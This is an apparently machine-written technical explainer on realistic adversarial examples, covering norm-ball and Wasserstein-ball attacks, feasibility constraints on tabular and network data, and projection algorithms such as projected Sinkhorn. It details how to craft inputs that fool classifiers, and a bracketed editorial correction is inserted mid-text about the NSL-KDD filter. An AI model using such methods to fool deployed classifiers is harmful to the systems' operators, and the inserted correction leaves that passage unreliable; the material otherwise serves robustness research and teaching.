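# Realistic adversarial examples: Wasserstein distance and feature-correlation constraints

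## What makes an adversarial input realistic

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had labeled the object correctly now mislabels it. Similar tricks worked on spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two research groups independently found they could produce such inputs using a model's gradients, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) recounts in its taxonomy of attacks.

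The definition doesn't limit the size of the alteration. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the habit of studying only tiny changes to one surprising early result on images, and argue that the resulting rules rarely match real threats. The habit did little harm to realism with photographs, since a slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph. But many small changes to the numbers in a loan application or a summary of a network connection produce a record that couldn't describe a real applicant or connection, and an attack that depends on such a record shows little about how the model would behave in use.

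A threat model states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls between the two. Most research on images allows any input within a fixed distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With two features, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball is a disc. A common L-infinity limit for images is 8/255, which lets each colour value, an integer from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. The allowed set can also be a Wasserstein ball, where distance depends on how much mass must move and how far.

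The usual way to search a norm ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The gradient here is a list of numbers, one per feature, giving how fast the model's error grows as that feature grows. PGD repeats two moves:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(gradient) )

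The part in brackets is the gradient step, which moves every feature by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the error. The projection Π replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it.

If PGD starts from a two-pixel image x = (0.50, 0.20) with radius ε = 0.03 and step size α = 0.02, and the gradient is (1.7, −0.4), the first step adds 0.02 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.02 from the second. The result, (0.52, 0.18), is inside the L-infinity ball and needs no correction. If the gradient's signs stay the same, the second step gives (0.54, 0.16). Each pixel is now 0.04 from its starting value, so the projection moves the point back to (0.53, 0.17). An L2 ball of the same radius would have allowed a smaller change, to about (0.521, 0.179). The L-infinity constraint doesn't penalize changing every feature at once, which matters a good deal when the features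 aren't pixels.

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on attacked inputs. At each step, the trainer runs PGD on the current batch, then updates the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem. The inner part searches for the allowed change that causes the largest error, and the outer part searches for model parameters that keep that error small. Adversarial training requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports current figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained models have an adversarial accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) of 27–64% and a clean accuracy of 82–94%. A conventionally trained reference model reaches 99.44% on clean images.

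Any protection from adversarial training covers only the set of allowed perturbations the trainer chose. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for what people perceive as similar, and said that better notions of similarity were an important direction for later work.

### Small changes, impossible records

Even for images, the norm of a perturbation is only a rough measure of how different the image looks to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the standard counterexamples. A slight rotation is almost invisible to a person but has a large norm, while erasing a few important edges can change what a person sees even though the norm is small.

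Limiting each feature's change to ε is an even worse guide to realism in tabular data. Analysts usually rescale each column to run from 0 to 1 before training, so the same ε allows a different change in each column's original units. A change of 0.03 is 30 million bytes in a byte count that runs to a billion, and it turns a 0 in a yes/no column into 0.03, which is not a valid value. Categories have the same problem because the usual encoding gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in exactly one of them. After a PGD step, a connection may be 0.97 TCP and 0.03 UDP, although a real connection uses only one of these protocols. Columns also depend on each other. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, changing only one of the three makes the record inconsistent.

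In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give an example of a small norm being misleading even though the record stays valid. Changing an applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one column, the fewest possible, but it describes a different applicant, whom a lender would be right to reject. Of the 53 studies of attacks on tabular models in their review, 34 still used a norm as an attack objective. They attribute this partly to frameworks inherited from work on images and partly to the lack of a standard alternative.

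*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the adversarial examples produced by seven well-known attacks could be real network traffic. The experiments used NSL-KDD, a benchmark of labelled network connections, and altered only the malicious ones, as an intruder would. The attacks, which included PGD and several others built for images, targeted a plain neural network with three hidden layers. A filter then discarded any record that broke the rules: yes/no fields had to be 0 or 1, a connection had to have exactly one protocol, and that protocol had to permit the service and status flag. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. For most attacks, severity (the paper's term for the harm done to the classifier) fell by 52.49% to 99.84% when only valid records were counted.

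The examples were also tested on other classifiers. The table lists some of the severities, in per cent, for PGD and for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters only a few features.

| Classifier attacked | PGD, before filter | PGD, after | JSMA, before filter | JSMA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 |
| Random forest | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 |
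| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 |
| Convolutional network | 54.38 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 |

PGD, which changes every feature, loses almost all of its effectiveness. JSMA keeps much more of its effectiveness against three of the four classifiers, and it becomes more effective against nearest neighbours.

The 80.3% is the worst rate found, not an average, and it comes from one dataset with no stated perturbation budget. The filter could also err in either direction. It checks types, categories and protocols but not the arithmetic between byte counts, packet counts and durations, so some records that pass may still be impossible. It may also reject records it should keep. The paper describes rounding yes/no fields to the nearest whole number, but its pseudocode casts them to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.97 into 0 and would throw out records that rounding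 would have saved. The broad finding still seems safe, because a drop from 54 to 0.16 leaves plenty of room for error.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the direction is not in much doubt, since NIST cites two earlier projects that also found attacks from continuous domains yielding infeasible examples in network security."]

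Against a convolutional network, PGD and three other attacks yielded no valid examples. Grini and colleagues read this as a sign that complex models are more robust. The attacks may instead have failed because of how they searched. An attack that ignores the rules during its search and filters out invalid records only at the end can miss valid adversarial records that a search confined to valid records would find.

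### Four meanings of "realistic"

A "realistic" adversarial input can mean one that is close to the original, possible under the rules of the domain, typical of the data, or not flagged by a detector. An input can have one of these properties and lack another.

Norm balls measure only how close an adversarial input is to the original, so an input inside one can still be impossible. Suppose a network flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes, and an attack raises the mean to 505 without changing the other two values. The mean changes by only one per cent, but no flow can have those three values. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which ran five L-infinity attacks on security classifiers without any validity rules, acknowledges that breaking such dependencies between features produces records no real flow could generate.

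The simplest rules a possible input must obey are record constraints, such as total bytes equalling packets times mean size, but satisfying them doesn't guarantee that the input is possible. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforces eight such identities on altered flows but acknowledges that some of these flows may not correspond to any real sequence of packets. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this as a gap between feature space, the numbers the model uses, and problem space, the actual program or packet that an attacker has to deliver. Their discussion of Android malware includes an attack that adds entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. The app still runs, so the change is possible, but a simple scan for unused permissions exposes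 it.

An input is typical when its combination of feature values is common in real data. An age of three and a height of 1.85 metres are each common, but not in the same person. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) presents an attack that alters the correlations between features while leaving each feature's own distribution nearly unchanged. A typical input need not be close to any original input. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) presents an attack that generates driving scenes with plausible environmental conditions that mislead a road-mapping system. The attack changes the look of the scene instead of adding faint noise, yet two vision-language models judged 79.9–84.4% of the generated scenes realistic, compared with 96.5–98.5% of unaltered scenes. These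 judgements concern appearance and are only indirect evidence of how often such scenes occur.

In the remaining sense, an input is realistic if an anomaly detector does not flag it. The detector scores each input by how unlike normal data it is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold, so the result depends on the particular detector and threshold. (A trained adversarial detector is instead a classifier that has learned to tell clean and adversarial inputs apart from labelled examples of both.) An anomaly detector's true-positive rate is the share of anomalous inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Among a million connections of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, which is why NIST stresses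 that this use of machine learning needs very low error rates of both kinds.

An input can also match the correlations between features without being typical. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input to fewer numbers and then rebuilds it, on the assumption that it will rebuild anomalies badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows how this assumption fails with two features that are always equal in normal data. The network learns to store one number and write it out twice. If the training values run from 0 to 1, the point (100, 100) is far from all the training data, yet the network rebuilds it with zero error. The much nearer point (0.5, 0.7) is rebuilt as (0.6, 0.6), so it looks more anomalous.

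Researchers disagree about whether a realistic adversarial input must also keep its original true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues list this as a separate requirement, but only 6 of their 53 studies considered it, compared with 44 for feasibility and 11 for plausibility. They also report an objection from Kireev and colleagues that if a fraudster gets a loan with a feasible application, the threat is real whether or not the true label changed. This seems right for security, but it is less convincing for measuring a model's errors, since a model that changes its prediction to match a new true label has made no error.

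### Who wants realistic adversarial inputs

Attackers need inputs that are possible and that evade detection, but they seldom need them to be close to the original. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and must evade software that matches video against the original broadcast. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers, who know the stream is illegal, do not mind the changes. NIST reports a similar case at a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and the researchers saw no sign of optimisation. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of any real attacker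 using gradients to evade detection.

Realism also matters to people who test deployed systems. If most of the examples that fool a model could never occur, the test overstates the danger, and money may go to the wrong defence. A test restricted to tiny changes can understate the danger because it misses larger realistic changes, such as cropping a video.

Physicists want realistic adversarial inputs even when there is no attacker. They train classifiers on simulated particle collisions and apply them to real ones, so a flaw in the simulation can affect the result. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) note that routine checks compare the distribution of each feature and the correlation matrix, and seldom go much further. They built an attack to find out what these checks could miss. When the task was to identify Higgs boson events, the attack changed the predicted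 class of 89% of events, averaged over ten runs, while barely changing the feature distributions or correlations. They propose using this share, called the fooling ratio, to estimate an upper bound on the error that an unnoticed flaw in the simulation could cause.

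## Wasserstein distance between two inputs

Norm balls do not account for where in an image a change falls. Scrambling the pixels of a photograph and its altered copy in the same way would leave the L-infinity and L2 distances between them unchanged. This is also why a slight shift of a whole picture has a large norm, because bright pixels become dark and dark pixels become bright along every edge. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting attacks by the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance treats brightness as mass spread over the pixels and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into the other, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it moves. The idea of comparing images this way dates back to at least 1989, and the measure is often called the "earth mover's distance".

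Let x and y be two images of n pixels each, with non-negative values that add up to 1. (Dividing every pixel by the image's total gives such values.) The cost matrix C has a row and a column for every pixel, and its entry C_ij is the cost of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. Wong and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the pixels, so staying put costs 0, a move to the next pixel in the row costs 1, and a move to a diagonal neighbour costs about 1.41. A transport plan Π is a table of the same shape, whose entry Π_ij is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. No entry may be negative. Row i must add up to x_i, the mass that pixel i has to give, and column j must add up to y_j, the mass that pixel j should end up with. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan that meets these conditions:

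W(x, y) = min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij · C_ij

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x contains every image within Wasserstein distance ε of x. Because the total mass is 1, a radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

Wong and colleagues compare Wasserstein distance with norms using a six-pixel image. Suppose the pixels lie in a row and the left half holds all the mass, so that x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Shifting the image one pixel to the right gives (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). The mass in each of the three bright pixels moves one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1.0, while the largest change in any pixel is 1/3.

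Spreading the mass evenly gives 1/6 in every pixel. One optimal plan keeps half of each bright pixel's mass in place and moves the other half three pixels to the right. The rows for pixels 4 to 6 would contain only zeros, since those pixels start with no mass.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
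| Pixel 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Column sum | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

This plan gives a Wasserstein distance of 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5, but no pixel changes by more than 1/6. The even grey is therefore closer to the original in L-infinity distance (1/6 against 1/3), while the shifted picture is closer in Wasserstein distance (1.0 against 1.5). Most people would agree with the Wasserstein ranking, since the bar is still visible in the shifted picture but not in the grey one.

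For pixels in a single row, the distance can be computed with a shortcut, which *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses to build intuition for a defence. The shortcut is to keep a running total of each image from the left, take the absolute difference between the two totals at every pixel, and add up the differences. The running totals are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the original and 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 1 for the even grey. The differences are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, which again add up to 1.5. Two-dimensional images have no such shortcut, so finding the plan with the least total movement means solving an optimisation problem.

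The optimal transport plan isn't always unique. For the one-pixel shift, moving the leftmost pixel's mass three places and leaving everything else where it is also gives a total of 1.0. Squaring the distances in the cost matrix breaks the tie, because the total is then 1 for moving each pixel's mass one place and 3 for the single jump. The p-Wasserstein distance generalises this by raising the ground distance to the power p, and the main image attacks of 2019 and 2020 used p = 1. Levine and Feizi chose a ground distance that counts steps along rows and columns, so a diagonal neighbour is 2 away instead of 1.41. In two dimensions this differs from the straight-line distance by at most a factor of √2, so they could convert their guarantee, the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks, to the straight-line version.

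A small Wasserstein ball still allows drastic changes to single pixels. If an image has 100 equally bright pixels, each holds 1% of the mass, and a radius of 0.01 is enough to move all of one pixel's mass to the pixel beside it. Wong and colleagues pointed out that this rules out a common way of proving a model robust, which tracks the range of values each pixel could take. Under a Wasserstein limit, each pixel could reach its minimum or maximum, so the ranges are uninformative.

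The first images from the attack nevertheless looked promisingly realistic. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten white digits on black, Wong and colleagues found that the changes followed the strokes of the digit, whereas an L-infinity attack also speckled the background. Part of this follows from the definition, since a black background has no mass to move. Wong and colleagues also let mass travel only within a 5-by-5 window to save computing time, so none could land more than two pixels from where it started. But Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the stroke-like look to the approximate search method. Their more exact attacks moved the mass of only a few pixels, and making the approximation cruder brought the stroke-like patterns back. An image can thus be very close to the original in Wasserstein distance and still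 contain a few specks that no camera or pen would produce.

### Dimmed and clipped images

The 2019 definition normalises images before comparing them, which discards their total brightness. Dividing every pixel of an image by the same number therefore leaves it at distance zero from the original, inside every Wasserstein ball around it. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) used this as an attack, dividing every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. A model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

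This is better evidence against the definition than against the model. Dividing by 30 turns a fully white pixel, 255 on the usual scale, into 8.5, so the digit is almost black on black and many people couldn't read it on a screen. The model was also never trained on such images, because Wong and colleagues' attack code rescaled each altered image to the original's total brightness, a condition missing from the written definition.

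Clipping causes a subtler problem. An attack that moves mass onto a bright pixel can push it above the maximum value of 1, and attacks that use norms cut off the excess. This is harmless in an L-infinity or L2 ball, because cutting a value back to the valid range brings it closer to the original. In a Wasserstein ball, clipping can increase the distance from the original. For example, a row of six pixels might have values (1.0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), a total of 2. An attack moves 0.2 from the second pixel to the first, which gives (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). A tenth of the mass has moved one step, so the distance is 0.1. Clipping reduces the first pixel to 1.0 and the total to 1.8. After normalising, the last pixel holds 28% of the mass instead of 25%, and the distance counts this increase as mass moved across the row. The distance rises to 0.167, well outside a ball of radius 0.1.

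The original attack rarely ran into this, because it often used less than half of its allowed distance and so had room to spare. When Hu and colleagues tried stronger attacks that reached the edge of the ball, clipping left the images over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. Their repaired ball adds two conditions to the old one:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, total of x′ = total of x, every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1 }

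W is still the distance between the normalised images. Hu and colleagues kept the attack inside this ball by building the pixel limit into its projection step, which makes clipping unnecessary. This increased the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78, and reusing intermediate results from one step to the next reduced it to 38.

Wu and colleagues, writing a few months later, define the distance only for images with equal total mass, so a clipped image has no defined distance from the original. They also state the budget as a proportion of that mass, and they enforce the pixel range with a separate correction at the end of the attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their strongest attack cut a model's accuracy to 42.6% before the correction but only to 63.4% after it. Impossible pixel values therefore accounted for part of the measured success. Grini and colleagues found a similar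 effect when they filtered out network records that couldn't exist, although in Wu's case much of the success remained after the correction.

Requiring equal totals also has a price. It excludes every overall change in brightness, including quite ordinary ones such as a cloud passing over the scene. Particle physicists had already found a less drastic solution. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2019), in *The Metric Space of Collider Events*, compare collisions whose total energies differ, and they add a penalty for the difference:

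EMD = min Σ_ij f_ij · θ_ij / R + | total energy of one event − total energy of the other |

Here f_ij is the energy that moves from particle i in one event to particle j in the other, θ_ij is the angle between the two particles, and R sets how heavily the formula weights moving energy compared with creating or destroying it. The plan moves only as much energy as the event with less total energy contains. For a digit dimmed by a factor of 30, the transport part of this formula would be zero, as before, but the penalty would equal 29/30 of the original brightness. *Which Metric on the Space of Collider Events?* (2021) notes that when the totals are equal, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Wasserstein distance divided by R.

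### The stronger attack and everyday changes

With a safe projection in hand, Hu and colleagues could test how robust the 2019 models really were. They changed two things in the gradient step. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient. Theirs follows the gradient itself, so the pixels that matter most to the classifier change the most. They also took larger steps, up to 6% of the image's total mass in a single pixel. The table gives the accuracy of the 2019 robust models, in per cent, at a scaled radius of 100. (The scaled radius is ε times the number of pixels. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, 100 corresponds to an ε of about 0.13.)

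| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 94 | 82 |
| With larger steps | 88 | 55 |
| With larger steps and the full gradient | 39 | 20 |

Most of the apparent robustness on MNIST came from the weakness of the attack used to measure it. The new attack was also much stronger against an ordinary MNIST model: it needed an average radius of 0.135 to fool the model on a test image, while the original attack needed 0.443. Enforcing the pixel limit without the better steps gave an average radius of 0.460, almost the same as the original attack's.

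Hu and colleagues then trained new models on examples from their own attack. At the same scaled radius of 100, these models were 81% accurate on MNIST and 52% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strong attack. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 41% at a scaled radius of 400 and to 14% at 800. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since Wu and colleagues soon published faster and more exact attacks and also used them in training. The episode is still a good reason to be wary of any robustness claim that rests on one attack.

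The Wasserstein distance was meant to describe changes that happen in the real world, such as shifts, rotations and blurring, and it does track the size of such changes better than a norm does. When Hu and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's width, the average Wasserstein distance roughly doubled each time, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2. The L2 distance went from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3. It levels off because once a thin stroke has moved clear of its old position, moving it further changes hardly any more pixels.

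Hu and colleagues tested whether their models trained against Wasserstein attacks also cope better with these everyday changes than standard models do. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Change to the test images | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
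| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3-pixel kernel | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 7-pixel kernel | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The robust models usually did worse. Hu and colleagues say the training helped only with blurring on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% for the mildest blur. But their figures also show a smaller gain for the 20° rotation on CIFAR-10. In most other rows, the robust model is less accurate on clean images and remains less accurate on the altered ones.

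One reason is that the everyday changes lie far outside the region where the training worked. Even the 5% shift, about a pixel and a half on MNIST, has a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, which corresponds to a scaled radius of roughly 780. At about that radius, the strong attack had already cut the robust MNIST model's accuracy to 14%. The window that limits how far mass may travel adds to the problem, because a 5-by-5 window can't represent a shift of more than two pixels. Hu and colleagues hoped that defences for larger radii would close the gap.

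They also gave another explanation, which is that a Wasserstein ball contains more than realistic changes such as shifts and blurs. In a real shift, all the mass moves the same way, and in a blur it spreads out evenly from each point. The ball also contains every disorderly rearrangement with the same total distance moved, weighted by mass, and an attack can use any of them. Hu and colleagues suggested limiting the variance of the moves in the transport plan. In the six-pixel example, the orderly slide has a variance of 0 because every move is one step to the right. The plan in which a third of the mass jumps three places has the same average move but a variance of 2. They didn't test this idea because the limit isn't convex and so doesn't fit the existing projection methods. As an easier substitute, they proposed smoothing the gradient before each step.

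### Data with and without mass

A Wasserstein distance between two inputs requires mass that can move and a sensible cost for moving it. Cuturi and Avis (2011), in *Ground Metric Learning*, warned that transport distances are useful only if the ground cost is well chosen, and proposed learning it from labelled examples. For images, the cost can be based on the distance between pixel positions. However, *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) argues that a distance based on moving mass across a whole image can be a poor measure of similarity when patches swap places, and compares the distributions of patches instead. Another option is a perceptual distance computed by a neural network, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that attackers can fool those networks too.

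Collision data fit the definition unusually well because energy is a real quantity that adds up and the angle between particles is a real distance. If one particle splits into two that fly in the same direction, the list of particles changes, but the distance defined by Komiske and colleagues between the original event and the new one is zero. They also proved that two events close in this distance must have similar values for a family of energy-weighted measurements. The user still has to set some inputs. *A Phase-Space Inclusive Figure of Merit Based in Optimal Transport* (2026) lists three, including the ground distance and an exponent that controls sensitivity to moves at different scales.

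In a time series, mass moves between time steps, and the distance it moves is the time between them. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A heartbeat that arrives slightly late is close to the original in Wasserstein distance but far from it in L1. Since the time steps form a single row, Wang and colleagues could use the running-total shortcut. Treating the values as mass is less literal here than with pixels, because a voltage can be negative. The Wasserstein distance alone also didn't guide the search well enough, so they first confined each step of the search to an L-infinity ball. Loosening this limit raised the success rate up to a point, after which the rate levelled off or fell. The fall was most noticeable on two of the three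 datasets they show.

A table row lacks both things the Wasserstein distance needs: amounts that can move between positions, and a distance between those positions. If an applicant is 42 years old, earns 50,000 and rents a flat, none of the age can move into income, and the two columns are not any distance apart. Adding up the changes column by column still leaves the problem of how to weigh them. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changing one category to another, say from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0], always produces a large, fixed L2 distance, while a numerical column can change by a little. The distance in that example is 1.41, whereas a numerical column scaled to run from 0 to 1 can contribute at most 1.

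Someone therefore has to set the costs by hand. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), which compares synthetic datasets with real ones, uses the plain difference for numbers and an infinite cost for any change of category. This is workable for comparing datasets, but as a limit on attacks it would prevent an intruder from switching protocol. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) limits what the attacker has to spend on changing each feature, instead of requiring the altered record to resemble the original. This suits fraud, where nobody compares the altered application with an original, though an affordable change can still produce an implausible record.

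In a tabular dataset, mass can be spread across the records. With a thousand records, each can carry a thousandth of the total, and a Wasserstein ball can limit how far the records move as a group, as in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025). The ground cost is then a distance between whole records, so comparing a category with a number is still difficult.

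## Computing Wasserstein attacks and training against them

A PGD attack returns to the allowed set after every gradient step. In an L-infinity ball this is easy, because any pixel that has changed too much goes back to its own limit. A Wasserstein ball has no separate limit for each pixel. Whether one pixel may brighten by 0.01 depends on where the extra mass comes from and on how much of the budget the other moves have used. Finding the nearest image inside the ball therefore means searching over images and transport plans at the same time. Let x be the original image, w the image after the gradient step and z the corrected image. The projection solves this problem:

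minimise ½ Σ_j (w_j − z_j)² over z and Π

Here Π must be a valid transport plan from x to z, with a total cost of at most ε.

For n pixels, the plan has n² unknown entries, or 614,656 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. For ImageNet photographs, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels, Wu and colleagues put the number in the billions, more than most graphics cards can store. A general-purpose solver could solve the MNIST problem once, but an attack may need hundreds of projections per image, and adversarial training runs the attack on every batch.

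### Projected Sinkhorn

In 2019, Wong and colleagues made the projection affordable by solving a slightly different problem. They added an entropy term to the quantity above:

γ Σ_ij Π_ij · log Π_ij

This term is lower for plans that spread mass more evenly. It is 0 for a unit of mass that all goes to one place and −0.69 for a unit split evenly between two. The constant γ controls how strongly the term favors spreading. Wong and colleagues used 1/1000 for MNIST and 1/3000 for CIFAR-10. They took the idea from Cuturi, who showed in 2013 that an entropy term makes ordinary Wasserstein distances much faster to approximate.

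With the entropy term, the best plan always has the same form:

Π_ij = exp(α_i) · exp(−ψ · C_ij − 1) · exp(β_j)

The dual variables α, β and ψ are numbers that enforce the conditions on the plan. Each pixel has an α for the mass that leaves it and a β for the mass that arrives. (This α is not the PGD step size.) A single ψ enforces the budget by penalizing each unit of distance that mass moves. For an MNIST image, the problem now has 1,569 unknowns instead of 614,656.

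The algorithm is called projected Sinkhorn, after an older method that rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn. It repeats three updates until the values settle:

1. The row update sets each α_i so that row i adds up to x_i. The formula is α_i = log x_i − log Σ_j exp(−ψ · C_ij − 1) · exp(β_j).
2. The column update sets each β_j so that column j adds up to the corrected pixel z_j, which equals w_j − γ · β_j. Since β_j appears on both sides of that equation, the solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of t · eᵗ.
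3. The budget update adds (cost − ε) / Σ_ij Π_ij · C_ij² to ψ. If the plan costs too much, the price of distance goes up. If the step would make ψ negative, the algorithm halves the step until it doesn't.

Suppose an image has two pixels, one step apart, with masses 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. If ψ is 1 and the two βs are equal, the row update keeps 73% of each pixel's mass in place and moves the other 27%. The plan costs 0.27, which is too much. The budget update raises ψ to 1.63, and the next row update moves only 16%. Further rounds bring the cost down to the budget. (This leaves out the column updates, which pull the result towards w.)

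Each round still processes a table of n² entries unless the attack limits how far mass can travel. The 5-by-5 window described earlier leaves at most 19,600 entries for an MNIST image, and the work grows with the number of pixels instead of its square. On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images, so a full attack of 400 steps would take around five minutes per batch. A 3-by-3 window was too small to break one of the MNIST models, while windows larger than 5 by 5 made little difference.

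At a radius of 0.1, the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. A radius of 0.01 was enough to fool it on a quarter of the images. MNIST classifiers were harder to fool. The attack needed a radius of 0.5 to succeed half the time and 1.0 to succeed 94% of the time. Rounding every pixel to black or white, a well-known defence against small pixel changes on MNIST, hardly helped. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with proven resistance to small L-infinity changes fell only from 66% to 61%, though 66% was already low.

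Wong and colleagues then used a shorter, 50-step attack for adversarial training. They let the radius grow during each attack and trained on the first image that fooled the model, so that the model wouldn't be robust up to one fixed radius and lose that robustness just beyond it. The resulting CIFAR-10 model was 80.7% accurate on clean images and 76% under attack at a radius of 0.1. As described earlier, Hu and colleagues cut this model's accuracy to 20% in 2020 with a stronger attack at a nominally similar radius.

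### Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe

Wong and colleagues pointed out that projected Sinkhorn always returns an image inside the ball, but that image isn't necessarily the nearest one. In 2020, Wu and colleagues measured the error. They generated two random 400-pixel images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto balls centred on the other. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie exactly on the boundary. With a radius of 1.0, the image is already inside the ball and shouldn't change. The table gives the result's true distance from the centre.

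| Projection | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, most entropy | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, less entropy | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, least entropy | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| Correct answer | 0.500 | 0.797 |

On 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, projected Sinkhorn's adversarial examples were on average only 0.11 from the originals. The shortfall arises because the entropy term favours plans that spread mass, including exchanges between neighbouring pixels. When two pixels exchange equal amounts of mass, the image stays the same, but both moves count towards the budget. A plan can therefore use up its whole budget while the image barely changes. This also explains why the 2019 attack needed very large gradient steps. With small steps, each projection pulled the image back towards the original and undid the progress. Reducing the entropy term further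 caused numerical errors.

Wu and colleagues got rid of most of the difficulty by attacking through the transport plan. The altered image is just the column sums of the plan, so the attack can adjust the plan's entries directly and never needs z as a separate unknown:

maximise the model's error on the column sums of Π

The only remaining constraints are that the entries are non-negative, each row i sums to x_i, and the total transport cost stays within the budget. Only the budget links the rows, and a single Lagrange multiplier ψ can remove that link.

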